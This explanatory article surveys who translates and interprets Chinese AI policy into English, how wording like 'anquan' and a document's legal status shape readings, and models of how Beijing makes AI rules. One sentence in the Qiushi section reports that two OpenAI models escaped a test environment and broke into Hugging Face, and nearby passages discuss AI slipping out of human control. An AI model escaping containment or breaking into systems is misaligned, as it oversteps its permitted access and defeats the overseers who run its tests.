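# English-Language Translators and Interpreters of Chinese AI Policy

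## Who translates Chinese AI policy into English, and how do they work?

The Chinese government publishes many plans, laws, draft rules, technical standards and speeches about how it means to develop and control artificial intelligence, nearly all of them in Chinese. Most people who argue about China's AI policy in English cannot read them, so they depend on a small group of scholars, lawyers, think-tank analysts and newsletter writers who translate or explain them. Most of this group works in the United States or Europe, but Concordia AI, which writes in English about AI safety in China, is based in Beijing.

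Graham Webster edits DigiChina, one of the main translation projects. Around 2020, in the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster said that a lot of what the Chinese government thinks and plans is public for anyone who reads Chinese, although the system is often opaque. Webster contrasted this with a common belief in Washington that Chinese tech policy is all secret. How much a document reveals depends first on who issued it.

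### The documents and their issuers

Xi Jinping and other Communist Party leaders set the direction of AI policy, largely through speeches. In July 2026 Xi gave the keynote at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference (WAIC). Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS, a German think tank on China, pointed out in DigiChina's *Forum* on the conference that this was rare. Xi's most substantial earlier remarks on AI came in study sessions of the Politburo, the Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. Companies do not have to act on a speech. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, described the officials' speeches at the conference as guidance that companies interpret and may benefit from following.

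The State Council, China's executive branch, issues plans and "opinions", and people disagree about how much force these have. Its 2025 opinions push AI into nearly every industry, and a trade-press article, OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI*, treats them as a directive roadmap for everyone from ministries to companies. People who work closely with such texts tend to think they have less force. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026) on the five-year plan for 2026–2030, Ben Murphy, a translation manager at Georgetown University, called the plan "long on aspirations and short on specifics". Paul Triolo, a technology analyst at the Asia Society Policy Institute, wrote there that five-year plans now amount to high-level guidance. This view seems right, at least for companies, because a plan may affect funding and officials' careers, but a company cannot violate a target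 for 2030.

The National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, and its Standing Committee pass laws. China has no single AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* describes a "small-incision" approach, with separate rules for different technologies and risks. Interviewed by Hendrix (2025) in *Unpacking China's Global AI Governance Plan*, Webster traced the whole structure to three general laws: the cybersecurity law, in force since 2017, and the data security and personal information protection laws, which followed in 2021.

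"Measures" rank below laws and are binding rules from government departments. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issues most AI measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* lists rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media such as deepfakes (2023) and generative AI (2023). A newer set covers chatbots that imitate human companions. Providers of these chatbots must complete a safety assessment and report to the provincial regulator before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users.

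The status of a text can change within months. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for Administration of Anthropomorphic Artificial Intelligence Interaction Services*, regulators put the companion-chatbot rules out for comment on 27 December 2025, adopted them on 10 April 2026 and brought them into force on 15 July. A translation made in January 2026 would therefore be of a draft. The final rules are binding, although their title still includes the word "interim".

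Standards supply the technical detail. The committee TC260 writes those on cybersecurity and AI safety, and CSET's *Translation Snapshot* (2025) shows how they develop. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document on generative AI that named more than 30 safety risks. A draft national standard on the same subject followed in May. The final version came in April 2025, but the public did not see it for another two months. Two companion standards, on data labelling and on training data, also became final in April 2025, but by 19 December CSET had still found no public full text of either, so English readers had only the drafts. CSET also thought it unclear how closely companies rushing to release models would follow any of these documents.

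Research institutes and scholars produce the last category of documents, which have no legal force. The best known institute is CAICT, which belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and publishes AI safety reports and tests of Chinese models. Law professors also circulate expert drafts, which are proposed laws with no official standing. In English, these can look very much like official texts.

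### The 2017 plan

The field as it exists now more or less began with the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council released on 20 July 2017. A complete English version was online twelve days later. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) jointly credits four people: Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre; Webster, then at Yale Law School; Triolo, then at the consultancy Eurasia Group; and Elsa Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military's use of technology. They thanked John Costello of New America for comments, took responsibility for any errors and gave an email address for corrections.

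In the plan, the State Council set targets for China's core AI industry to exceed 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and a trillion by 2030, when China would be "the world's primary AI innovation center". The plan also has a frank paragraph on what China lacked, from original results in basic theory to high-end chips. Someone who read only a news summary could easily have missed that paragraph.

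The translators stayed close to the Chinese, so the English is hard to read, with long chains of slogans. Chinese official prose often leaves out the subject of a sentence, and where the translators had to supply one, they put it in square brackets, usually as "[China]". They first called the document the "Next Generation" plan, but in October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other work. The earlier wording had already spread, and *In Their Own Words*, a republication of the translation by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, uses "Next" in its introduction.

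Creemers was posting his own translations of Chinese media and internet rules on his blog, China Copyright and Media, well before AI policy had much of an English readership. He also co-founded DigiChina. *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the commentary that the four translators published on the same day as their translation of the 2017 plan, opens with his reading of the plan. That reading is still one of the more useful guides to Chinese planning documents.

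Creemers compares Chinese policymaking to a champagne pyramid. The top glass holds the "dominant contradiction", the tension that the leadership believes defines a historical period. In 2017 this was the gap between the nation's material needs and its lagging productivity. Smaller problems cascade down from it, and officials must solve them all to move on to the next stage. AI is meant to remedy many of these problems at once, including the cost of healthcare in an ageing country, city traffic and unaccountable officials. Military modernisation is only one of several goals, and Creemers thought it was a mistake to see the plan merely as a ploy for world domination.

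Creemers also warned against reading every line as policy. Unlike the Moon landing, which had one clear objective, the AI plan is in his account closer to a child's list for Santa, with little on method beyond spending money and some phrases included only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. China's earlier drive to put its government and economy online also had too many aims. It produced some hugely successful internet companies, but also security problems that remained in 2017. Creemers still took the AI plan seriously, because drafting it took real political capital and he expected considerable resources to follow.

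His three co-translators agreed with him on the English wording of the whole document but stressed other things in it. Triolo and Webster saw a science ministry trying to stay relevant. Kania gave more room to national defence and to the possibility that China would overtake the United States.

### DigiChina after 2017

DigiChina grew out of that collaboration. Webster told the Stanford Cyber Policy Center that the group worked informally at first, then set up at New America with a partner in Leiden. By about 2020, more than 40 people had contributed and the project had published over 80 translations and analyses. DigiChina is now based at Stanford University. Its major funder is the Ford Foundation, and it earlier received money from an AI ethics initiative of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and the MIT Media Lab. It covers technology policy in general, including AI, cybersecurity, data rules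 and China's push for technological independence.

Translation has since become a smaller part of the work. In April 2023 the project led its newsletter with an English version of China's draft rules on generative AI. In August 2025 Webster told Hendrix that translation had become "a little less important" and that the project now wrote occasional long reports on particular topics. One of these, from December 2025, surveys China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 the project's typical product is the forum, in which specialists each write a few hundred words on a new document or event. It published one in March on the five-year plan and another in July on Xi's conference speech.

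A forum suits readers who want to know what a text means but would never have read a translation of it. However, they get eight or ten judgements and a few quoted phrases, and have to trust that the phrases were well chosen.

### China Law Translate

Jeremy Daum, a lawyer at Yale's Paul Tsai China Center, started China Law Translate in 2013 for what he called selfish reasons, because he needed the translations himself. China had just revised its criminal procedure law, which has 290 articles. The supreme court had added a 548-article interpretation, the national prosecutor's office had added a 708-article one, and the police ministry had added 376 articles of rules. Daum said in China Law & Policy's *Do We Still Need to Translate China's Laws?* (2015) that colleagues were all translating the same passages separately and seldom sharing the results.

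Daum's answer was a kind of wiki that split each document into single sentences, which any visitor could click on to translate or correct. The site recorded every change so that editors could undo vandalism, and it showed the original Chinese for sentences nobody had translated yet. Contributors were volunteers, and the most active could earn a T-shirt. When asked how he guaranteed accuracy, Daum laughed and said that he didn't, but that readers could fix the errors they saw. That was perhaps optimistic, since only about 1% of visitors had ever opened the translation panel. About a fifth of the traffic came from people in China reading Chinese law in Chinese, apparently because the site was easier to search than the alternatives.

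Daum translates public law, which governs how the state deals with people, and leaves business law to commercial services that charge for it. He likes drafts that nobody else will bother with. In 2015 the busiest pages on his site included the draft laws on domestic violence and counter-terrorism. This focus fits his research, which ChinaFile describes as mainly about criminal procedure, especially the protection of juveniles and the mentally ill. In The China Project's *Why the law matters in China* he criticises the "techno-authoritarian" story about China and explains what the country's "social credit system" is and is not. By March 2025 he was also covering AI, and The Wire China's *Jeremy Daum on How Beijing is Controlling China's AI Industry* (2025) presents him as a guide to the subject. His site covers AI through articles of law, the obligations they impose and drafts open for comment.

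### CSET

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), founded at Georgetown University in 2019, writes for American decision-makers about the security implications of new technology. Its translation manager, Ben Murphy, spent 14 years at the Central Intelligence Agency, in jobs that included linguist and analyst, according to his CSET page.

Most of the money is philanthropic. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, as the only donor in the top bracket, above $10 million. The newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk says in *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that the foundation created CSET. Open Philanthropy does not appear in the 2025 donor list in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), where the largest donors are Craig Falls and Google.org and the chipmaker Nvidia is among the small donors. None of this shows that funders choose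 the texts, and CSET says that its own staff and policymakers' questions set the research agenda.

CSET's translations are the most carefully labelled of any here. Its *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026) is typical. The first page gives the title and issuing ministries in both languages, and links to the Chinese source and an archived copy. It also gives the date on the original document, the date the ministry generated it and the date it went online. It names an outside agency, Etcetera Language Group, as translator and Murphy as editor. The translation adds Chinese terms in brackets where the English might mislead. Footnotes explain government programmes and difficult words such as *anquan* (安全), which covers both "safety" and "security". For another term, the footnote refers readers to a DigiChina essay.

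CSET places a short summary above all this, and it reflects the centre's own interests. The summary of the education plan lists "improving the effectiveness of classroom surveillance of teachers and students" among the plan's uses of AI. This may refer to a provision that reads, in CSET's own translation, "Intelligent technologies shall be used to analyze classroom teaching behavior", with the stated purpose of helping teachers improve. "Surveillance" may well be the right word for what would happen in practice, but it is an interpretation, and readers see it before they reach the text itself.

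CSET's selection leans the same way. Its earlier translations include a local plan for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology between civilian and military users, and a list of candidates for a programme to recruit scientists from abroad. But it also translates industrial policy and AI standards. Anyone can request a translation through a form on its website.

The drawback is that the translations appear weeks or months after the originals. The education plan went online in China on 10 April 2026, and the English translation is dated 13 July. A set of opinions on AI in manufacturing took just under eight weeks, going by the dates on CSET's *Implementation Opinions on "AI + Manufacturing"* (2026). The government's guidelines for AI standards took fifteen months. When CSET published its translation of draft ethics-review rules, the final text was already out, according to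 Digital Watch's *China AI ethics draft translated by Georgetown's CSET*.

### ChinAI

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has run the newsletter ChinAI since 2018. It is the least official of the projects in manner and material. Ding translates Chinese writing about AI, much of it journalism and commentary, while the other projects mostly translate documents. Everyone gets the same issues free, and readers who can afford to pay do so by tipping. Full translations are in public Google Docs, where anyone can comment. ChinAI (2025) describes the translations as informal and allows others to share excerpts with credit.

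ChinAI's *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, explains how readers help choose articles. Ding previews ten from the past week or so, each with a note on the outlet that published it, and readers vote by email or in the comments for the one they want to read in full. Votes from paying subscribers count for more. One voter ranked a professor's lecture third and admitted to being biased because they had taken the professor's course.

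Only one of the ten items in that issue comes from a government body, a CAICT safety test of AI agents. Others cover the high return rate of companion robots, user reactions to a chatbot's new paid tier, and how the delivery company Meituan trained a very large model on 50,000 Chinese chips. In the Meituan item, Ding corrects other outlets' reports that two rival models were trained entirely on Chinese chips. Readers can vote only for items Ding has already picked, but their votes probably shift the newsletter towards what an English-speaking audience already finds interesting.

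Over the same months, ChinAI's readers saw companies short of money and customers, arguing about products, while CSET's readers saw ministries laying out what schools and factories must do with AI. Both sets of translations were competent and came from real Chinese texts, but someone who follows only one has no way of noticing what is missing.

### Interpret: China, and a study of selection

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, launched Interpret: China in February 2022 with funding from the Ford Foundation and the Carnegie Corporation of New York; Carnegie supports it now. Unlike the other projects, it publishes its criteria for choosing what to translate. According to CSIS, the editors weigh the standing of the author and publisher and how widely a piece is cited. They also consider whether it gives the official line or a new argument that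 might affect policy, whether it reveals a range of debate, and whether its authors mean it as a signal to audiences at home or abroad. These criteria admit essays by scholars that a site devoted to law would not carry. The project's stated goal is "a more objective understanding of China", though CSIS concedes that translation involves subjective judgement.

A paper in the translation journal *Babel* disputes that phrase. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)* compares 335 Chinese texts in the archive with their English versions, using word counts and close reading. It finds no major pattern of distortion in the translations. It argues that the slant comes from the choice of texts before translation and the framing added afterwards. The archive's texts repeatedly cover geopolitical and security competition and economic development, with bursts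 of attention to Taiwan. Faithful translation preserves a tone of grievance and urgency in the originals, which the framing can then use for a different purpose.

This is the best available evidence that selection matters more than mistranslation. But the study's corpus is limited to the archive itself, so it can show what CSIS chose but not how far that selection differs from what Chinese authors were writing at the time. One would generally expect a foreign-policy think tank to pick foreign-policy texts, but the selection becomes a problem when readers take it to represent China as a whole.

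These projects share people, so readers can't simply check one against another. Kania, who helped translate the 2017 plan, and Bill Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism, are both on CSIS's advisory board. Murphy of CSET and Triolo both contribute to DigiChina's forums. Agreement among several of these outlets is still evidence, but weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected outlets would be.

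### What machine translation has changed

Anyone can now use machine translation to get a rough English version of a Chinese rule within minutes of its release. In April 2026 a blogger posted Google's full translation of the final ethics-review measures in *Chinese Government on AI Ethics* (2026), called it "very clumsy" and asked whether anybody had a better one. Professionals use these tools too. Sinocism labels its English version of Li's *Strengthening Translation Capacity in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Chinese newspaper article about the future of translators, "Translated by ChatGPT, edited by Sinocism.com".

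Ding addressed the question earlier in ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, a translation of an essay by a working Chinese translator. The essayist's best example is a study's finding of "limited evidence" that bilingual children are slower to learn to speak. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, but Google Translate and ChatGPT both produced Chinese meaning that there was some evidence for it. The Chinese read smoothly and meant nearly the opposite of the original. Models have improved enormously since her test, and today's may well get the sentence right. Still, this is the kind of error to worry about with official Chinese, because a stock phrase can mean something its separate words do not, and a fluent translation gives the reader no reason to check.

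Cheap translation helps most with the many lesser-known documents that no translation project would have reached. It helps less when readers don't know that a document exists or can't tell a ministry's binding rule from a professor's proposal. It can't help with texts that China withholds, such as the two data standards that CSET was still looking for eight months after they became final.

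## How do wording and legal status change what a document seems to say?

### Safety, security or both

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute, published a report with the word *anquan* in its title, which can mean "safety" or "security". Jeffrey Ding, in ChinAI, translated the title as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, described what appears to be the same document as a report on "AI safety". "AI security" would also be a defensible translation.

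To an English reader who follows AI, "safety" suggests that CAICT worries about the models themselves, including loss of control (失控), the risk that an AI system acts outside effective human control. "Security" brings to mind hackers, foreign enemies and the police. The report covers both. According to ChinAI, it warns of "value alignment lapses", in which a model's aims drift from what people want. It also warns about black-market hacking tools on the code-sharing site GitHub that anyone could set up in under five minutes. Its four authors have ties to CAICT, an industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. Few readers would expect a discussion of alignment if the title used only "security", or the police ministry's involvement if it used only "safety".

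So Ding's slash is the most accurate of the three, though it's clumsy and leaves the reader to work out which sense applies where. Ding doesn't add an explanatory note or use the slash consistently, listing tricks for getting past a model's safeguards under "AI security risks" but calling CAICT's tests of models an "AI Safety benchmark". Concordia AI also switches between the words, and its account of the "safety" report includes "security" evaluations of coding models. These choices are reasonable because the context usually settles the meaning, but a reader who sees two English words will naturally assume that the Chinese authors were drawing a distinction. CSET's footnotes on the word guard against this.

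Choosing between "safety" and "security" is harder in slogans, which have little context. Chinese officials constantly pair "development" with *anquan*, which can mean either. When Justice Minister He Rong spoke about future AI legislation in March 2026, the state news agency's English report, Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026), said the minister wanted to "ensure both development and security". When the Politburo held a study session on AI in 2025, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called it a meeting on "AI development and safety". Both presumably translate the same Chinese phrase. Xinhua's wording suggests that the minister wants growth and a strong state, while Concordia AI's suggests that the leadership wants growth but worries about the technology. Neither translation is a mistake. Both translators are specialised in a way, since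 Xinhua writes for the state and Concordia AI for people who work on AI safety.

### The "intelligence explosion" article

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal, printed Qing's article *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing (2026) wrote that frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. Qing then warned in one sentence that during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*) AI might develop goals that don't match human expectations, and that major *anquan* risks threatening human survival might even appear.

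Here *anquan* has to mean "safety". Later in the article, Qing uses the same word for "security", telling countries to stop stretching the concept of "national security" and putting their own security above that of others. Qing is objecting to export controls by "individual countries", which are unnamed but almost certainly the United States and its partners. Using one English word throughout would mistranslate one of the passages, but using two hides the link between them from English readers. That link helps the argument in Chinese that because everyone faces the same *anquan* risks, no country should claim *anquan* for itself alone.

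The dispute over this article, however, has mostly been about 智能爆发. jacquesthibs (2026), in the LessWrong forum post *Trump on superintelligence*, translated it as "intelligence explosion" but reported that some Chinese readers take it more loosely, as "intelligence burst". In English, "intelligence explosion" is a technical term for a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones still. A closer Chinese match is 智能爆炸, which uses the ordinary word for a bomb going off. *Baofa* (爆发) can also mean an outbreak or a boom. In June 2026, a scholar's essay used it for the rise of deep learning, where "boom" is plainly the right translation. The essay appeared in Qiushi's *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), a set of articles from a related Party journal. On the looser reading, Qing means only that AI is improving very fast.

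"Explosion" still seems the better translation. Earlier in the article, Qing describes AI as a technology that can iterate on itself and says that advanced agents show signs of "continuous self-evolution". That is close to the English concept, and a boom in AI products wouldn't obviously lead a model to form goals of its own. But the term appears only once, and Qing never defines it. Translating it as "burst" weakens the account of how the danger arises, but the sentence still warns about human survival.

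Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, called the article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Sheehan (2024) had already argued in an August article for Carnegie that AI safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition.

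The idea had already appeared in less authoritative documents. In early 2025 China's newly formed AI safety association circulated a list of priorities that, according to ChinaTalk, included warning thresholds for systems posing "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". That November, experts working under the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator (the CAC) organises, wrote that advanced AI put "even human survival" at risk, as AI Safety in China noted at the time.

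*Qiushi*'s own website offers a closer comparison. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, the site ran a commentary on who should take the blame if AI gets out of control, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (Zhong, 2026). Zhong presented the threat to human survival as Elon Musk's opinion, quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun on the other side, and concluded that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk. Four months later, Qing made the claim about human survival directly in the printed journal, without citing Musk or LeCun.

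jacquesthibs also gives the case for caution, which is that some may take the article as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. The byline gives some support to this. It consists of two characters, 青原 (Qing Yuan), with no job or institution, and may well be a pen name. In May, by contrast, Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*, wrote about AI for the same journal under a real title, as president of CAICT. One knows whose views those are. With Qing, a reader can infer that the editors approved of the piece, but not that any ministry had agreed to it.

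The article's proposals are better evidence than its byline. They were not new for the journal, although the article's account of the problem was. Qing doesn't call for slowing AI development. The article recommends sharing tools that detect deepfakes and trace software flaws, giving poorer countries computing power, and starting international cooperation with "low-sensitivity" subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Qing's sentence on keeping AI under human control also appears almost word for word in Zhong's July commentary, and both writers probably took it from Xi's speech at that month's World AI Conference.

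Official rhetoric was also moving in more than one direction. In September, after a week of warnings from Silicon Valley about human extinction, China rejected what it saw as "fearmongering", according to *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's main English newspaper, The Straits Times. Qing's article supports the conclusion that the Party's main journal will now print a plain statement of the survival risk, but it would be a mistake to tell a company or a foreign government that China had adopted a new policy on it.

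### The path towards an AI law

In legislation, the verb is usually the word to watch. The best English guide to Chinese legislation is NPC Observer, a website and newsletter run by Changhao Wei, which reached its tenth anniversary in October 2026. In its *2025 Recording & Review Report*, Wei promised to keep covering the legislature's sessions, public consultations and other major news, but warned that reports might take longer to appear.

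The State Council first announced plans for an "AI Law" in 2023, according to AI Safety in China. The State Council is the executive, so it can draft and submit a law but can't pass one. The legislature's more recent plans were vaguer, and by late 2025 Concordia AI interpreted them to mean that a comprehensive law was still under consideration but not urgent. The legislature did revise the Cybersecurity Law to add a clause on AI, but AI Safety in China noted that the clause created no new legal requirements.

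Meanwhile, NPC delegates kept proposing an AI law. In 2025 they submitted 268 legislative bills of all kinds, and the legislature's specialised committees reported on them at the end of the year. Changhao Wei's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* omits the AI law because the latest reports had no meaningful news about it. A headline saying that Chinese lawmakers have submitted a bill for an AI law can therefore be true but have little significance.

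In March 2026 Zhao Leji, chairman of the Standing Committee, presented its annual report. According to a summary by the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), the committee would "advance the formulation" of laws on state-owned assets, finance and activities in Antarctica, and "strengthen research on legislation" for AI. NPC Observer hosts a draft English text of the speech, Zhao's *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (2026), and its cover refers readers to the official Chinese version that Xinhua was to release. That caution is useful when so much depends on a verb, but the difference here is clear enough to show that an AI law was being studied while the other laws were being written.

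Three days later the justice minister used similar language. According to Xinhua, China would introduce rules on airspace management "this year" and "accelerate research" on AI legislation, for which no deadline was given.

The Standing Committee and the State Council both had their annual legislative plans for 2026 released on 11 May. Xinhua's *China outlines legislative priorities for 2026* (2026) lists Standing Committee projects ranging from childcare services to cross-border corruption, but no AI law. The State Council sounded much keener on AI legislation. *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026), from the regulatory news service MLex, summarised its plan as promising to "accelerate comprehensive AI legislation".

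That is stronger than "research", but it still falls well short of a bill. In China IP Law Update's translation, *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), the promise appears in the preface, while the same plan commits the State Council to submitting a draft amendment to the Road Traffic Safety Law to the legislature. The word "comprehensive" is also ambiguous in English, because it could describe one law that covers everything or broad changes to many laws. MLex then lists faster improvements to the rules on data, computing power, algorithms and cybersecurity, among other things, which fits the second meaning at least as well as the first.

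Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar who led one of the expert drafts of an AI law, had already argued for something like the second meaning. In two newspaper essays summarised by AI Safety in China, Zhang wrote that legislative plans are not rigid blueprints, and that their changed phrasing meant lawmakers would update the whole legal system instead of rushing out one AI law. They could, for example, deal with AI in cars when they revised the road traffic law. Having spent years drafting an AI law, Zhang has a reason to say that the project is evolving and hasn't stalled. Still, the account has held up fairly well, since the 2026 plans include the traffic amendment but not a separate AI law.

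### What a listing is worth

A legislative plan sets out what ministries and committees should work on, but listing a law doesn't oblige the Standing Committee to vote on it by a certain date, or at all. Absence from a plan is also weak evidence that a law has been dropped, especially when there are two plans. China IP Law Update first reported that the Trademark Law was missing from the State Council's plan for 2026, although a draft had gone out for comment in December. Wei pointed out that it was in the Standing Committee's plan, and the site added a correction. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) records that the Standing Committee approved the revised law on 26 June, less than seven weeks after the plans came out.

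Categories within a plan can mislead in the same way. The law firm ADVANT Nctm found that the State Council had already finished several regulations that its 2025 plan listed only as "preparatory". One of these, on value-added tax, was approved that December and took effect on 1 January 2026. An AI law could therefore in principle move quickly once the leadership wanted it. But by late 2026 there was no official timetable for one, and on 15 October Concordia AI's AI Safety in China was still reporting on "expert draft AI Laws".

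These expert drafts are the easiest documents in the field to misread. The State Council's 2023 announcement prompted several groups of scholars, some of them influential, to write their own model laws. DigiChina put "Expert Proposal" in the title of its August 2023 forum on one of these drafts, but people can easily drop that label when they describe the draft. AI Safety in China reported that in 2025 one group added whistleblower protection to its draft and widened the scope of ethics reviews. A natural headline for this, "China's draft AI law adds whistleblower protection," would wrongly attribute the scholars' draft to the government.

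The same could easily happen to a proposal by Zhou Hui, a senior scholar at the state-run Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who led another of the model laws. In an essay that AI Safety in China describes, Zhou called for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of extremely dangerous AI. But Zhou proposed this as a further step after a comprehensive law had passed, and acknowledged that China's legal scholars disagree about whether the country needs such a law now.

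News coverage also presents officials' personal views as China's position. In April 2026 Wang Hongyu, a division chief in a research office under the Standing Committee, published an article on AI legislation in an academic journal. MLex reported on it under the headline *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). The report's text makes clear that these are Wang's views. Someone in that job probably knows what legislators are thinking, but a division chief's journal article has much less authority than "China" in the headline implies.

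Jeremy Daum of China Law Translate has spent years correcting a misreading of "social credit". Foreign reporters treated a State Council planning document, pilot schemes in a few cities and a private company's rating of its own customers as one system. They described a single national score for every citizen, which none of these sources had set up. Each source was real, and a better translation of any one of them would not have helped much. Daum separated them and asked who had issued each one and whom it bound.

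### The ethics-review rules

China's rules on ethics reviews for AI can confuse readers through both their wording and their legal status. CSET translated a draft of these "trial" measures. Like "interim" in the title of the companion-chatbot rules, "trial" usually means that the rules apply now and that the government expects to revise them later, so the April 2026 version is final even though its title includes the word "trial".

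According to Digital Watch's summary, the draft applied to companies as well as universities and hospitals, and covered any AI research or development that might pose ethical risks to health, dignity, the environment, public order or sustainable development. Organisations with the means would set up their own ethics committees, and others could hire an outside review centre. Applicants would have to describe their algorithms, where their data came from and how they had tested the system. Reviewers would generally have 30 days to approve a project, reject it or ask for changes, and normally 72 hours in an emergency.

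Projects in a higher-risk category would need a second review by experts. The category covered highly autonomous decision-making where safety or health was at stake, systems merging humans and computers that strongly affect behaviour or emotions, and models able to "mobilise public opinion or channel social consciousness". The Chinese category of "ethics review" therefore includes the state's interest in what the public thinks, as well as the concerns about patients and consent that an English reader will probably associate with the term.

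Reviewers would recheck an approved project at least every twelve months, or every six for the higher-risk group. All these figures come from the draft, and CSET was still translating the final version when it published them. A company planning its reviews would need to check each deadline against the Chinese text of April 2026.

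## How do interpreters explain what drives China's AI policy?

### Who makes the rules

Matt Sheehan has spent several years collecting evidence against a common assumption among foreign commentators, that Xi Jinping personally decides everything important in China, including the rules on AI. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he calls his method reverse engineering. He splits a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, then traces each one back through state media, scholarship and company reports to its source.

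Sheehan calls the resulting model a "policy funnel". It has four layers:

1. A new technology, business or public event creates a problem.
2. Xi's priorities and Party ideology shape how officials understand the problem, and rule out some answers.
3. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies argue about what to do. Sheehan calls this layer the "world of ideas".
4. Ministries and Party bodies write the rule, competing with one another for control of it.

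Proposals don't pass neatly from one layer to the next, and Sheehan says they often "pinball" between them.

*Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan 2024) applies the funnel to the 2022 rules on synthetic media. In February 2019 an internet user replaced one actress's face with another's in a clip from a 1994 television drama. The clip went viral, and its maker removed it and apologised within two days. By April a subcommittee of the legislature had announced an amendment to the civil code against such fakes. That August a face-swapping app called Zao topped Apple's Chinese app store, and in November the CAC rushed out a rule with vague labelling requirements. Meanwhile an industry alliance led by CAICT was studying deepfakes at the CAC's request, collecting examples from companies and drafting tests for detection software.

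In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report calling the word "deepfake" unscientific and unfair to a useful technology. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a term that had never appeared in state media. The Party's Central Committee still wrote "deepfakes" when it called for regulation that December, but the CAC's draft of January 2022 used "deep synthesis" in its title. This may have partly backfired on Tencent, because its report had extended the term to cover AI-generated text and image enhancement, and the regulators adopted that broad definition too. They signed the final rules on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

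Sheehan can't say how Tencent's term reached the drafters, so his evidence here is mostly the order of events. He also concedes that deepfakes never went through much ideological analysis, so the second layer explains little in this case. He has better evidence for the origin of a provision in the recommendation algorithm rules that protects workers whose hours and pay an algorithm sets. People who advised on the drafting told him that the provision came from a 2020 magazine exposé about food-delivery drivers and the public anger that followed.

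Because the method starts from adopted rules, it reveals little about proposals that officials rejected. It has also been better for explaining policy than for forecasting it. In 2023 Sheehan thought a draft national AI law might appear that year or the next, but there was still no official draft in late 2026.

Sheehan's later paper with his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan 2025), helps to explain the delay. They argue that Beijing loosens control over AI when it feels behind and tightens it when it feels strong. From 2017 to early 2020 it invested heavily and regulated little. Then Chinese companies came to dominate facial recognition, the economy rebounded from the first Covid lockdown, and the government cracked down on technology firms. ChatGPT's release in late 2022 ended Beijing's confidence, just as growth slumped.

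The 2023 rules on generative AI are the best evidence for this account. The CAC's April draft required companies to ensure the truth and accuracy of training data, which no developer of a large language model could do. Scholars published objections, companies including Baidu lobbied quietly, and the July version was much less strict. The state's economic planning agency signed it second, ahead of five other bodies, and in China the order of signatures signals influence. Plans for a comprehensive AI law were delayed in the same period.

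Until 2025, though, technological confidence and economic growth rose and fell together, so the history can't show which one officials were responding to. That changed when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model close to the best American ones while the economy was still weak. Singer and Sheehan don't predict how Beijing will respond, and the signs they found were mixed. Some DeepSeek employees had reportedly surrendered their passports, while local governments were rushing to use the company's models.

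### What leaders want

In 2023 Sheehan listed three main goals behind the rules: first and overridingly to control information, then to deal with AI's effects on society and to become the world leader in AI. He described leading the world in AI *regulation* as only "nice-to-have". That judgement may need revising, since China launched a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026.

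MERICS and the consultancy Trivium China follow the same leaders for more specific audiences. MERICS advises the German parliament and government, and its *Getting China right* also lists companies, industry associations and NGOs among MERICS's users. Its budget was almost €4 million in 2024. MERICS's *Transparency* page says that 52.6% of its funding came from the foundation Stiftung Mercator and that the German government had decided to add €500,000 a year. Other funders included the European Commission and British ministries. MERICS's 56 member organisations, 32 of them public bodies, get privileged access to its expertise but contribute only about 6% of the budget, and MERICS says they have no influence on its findings.

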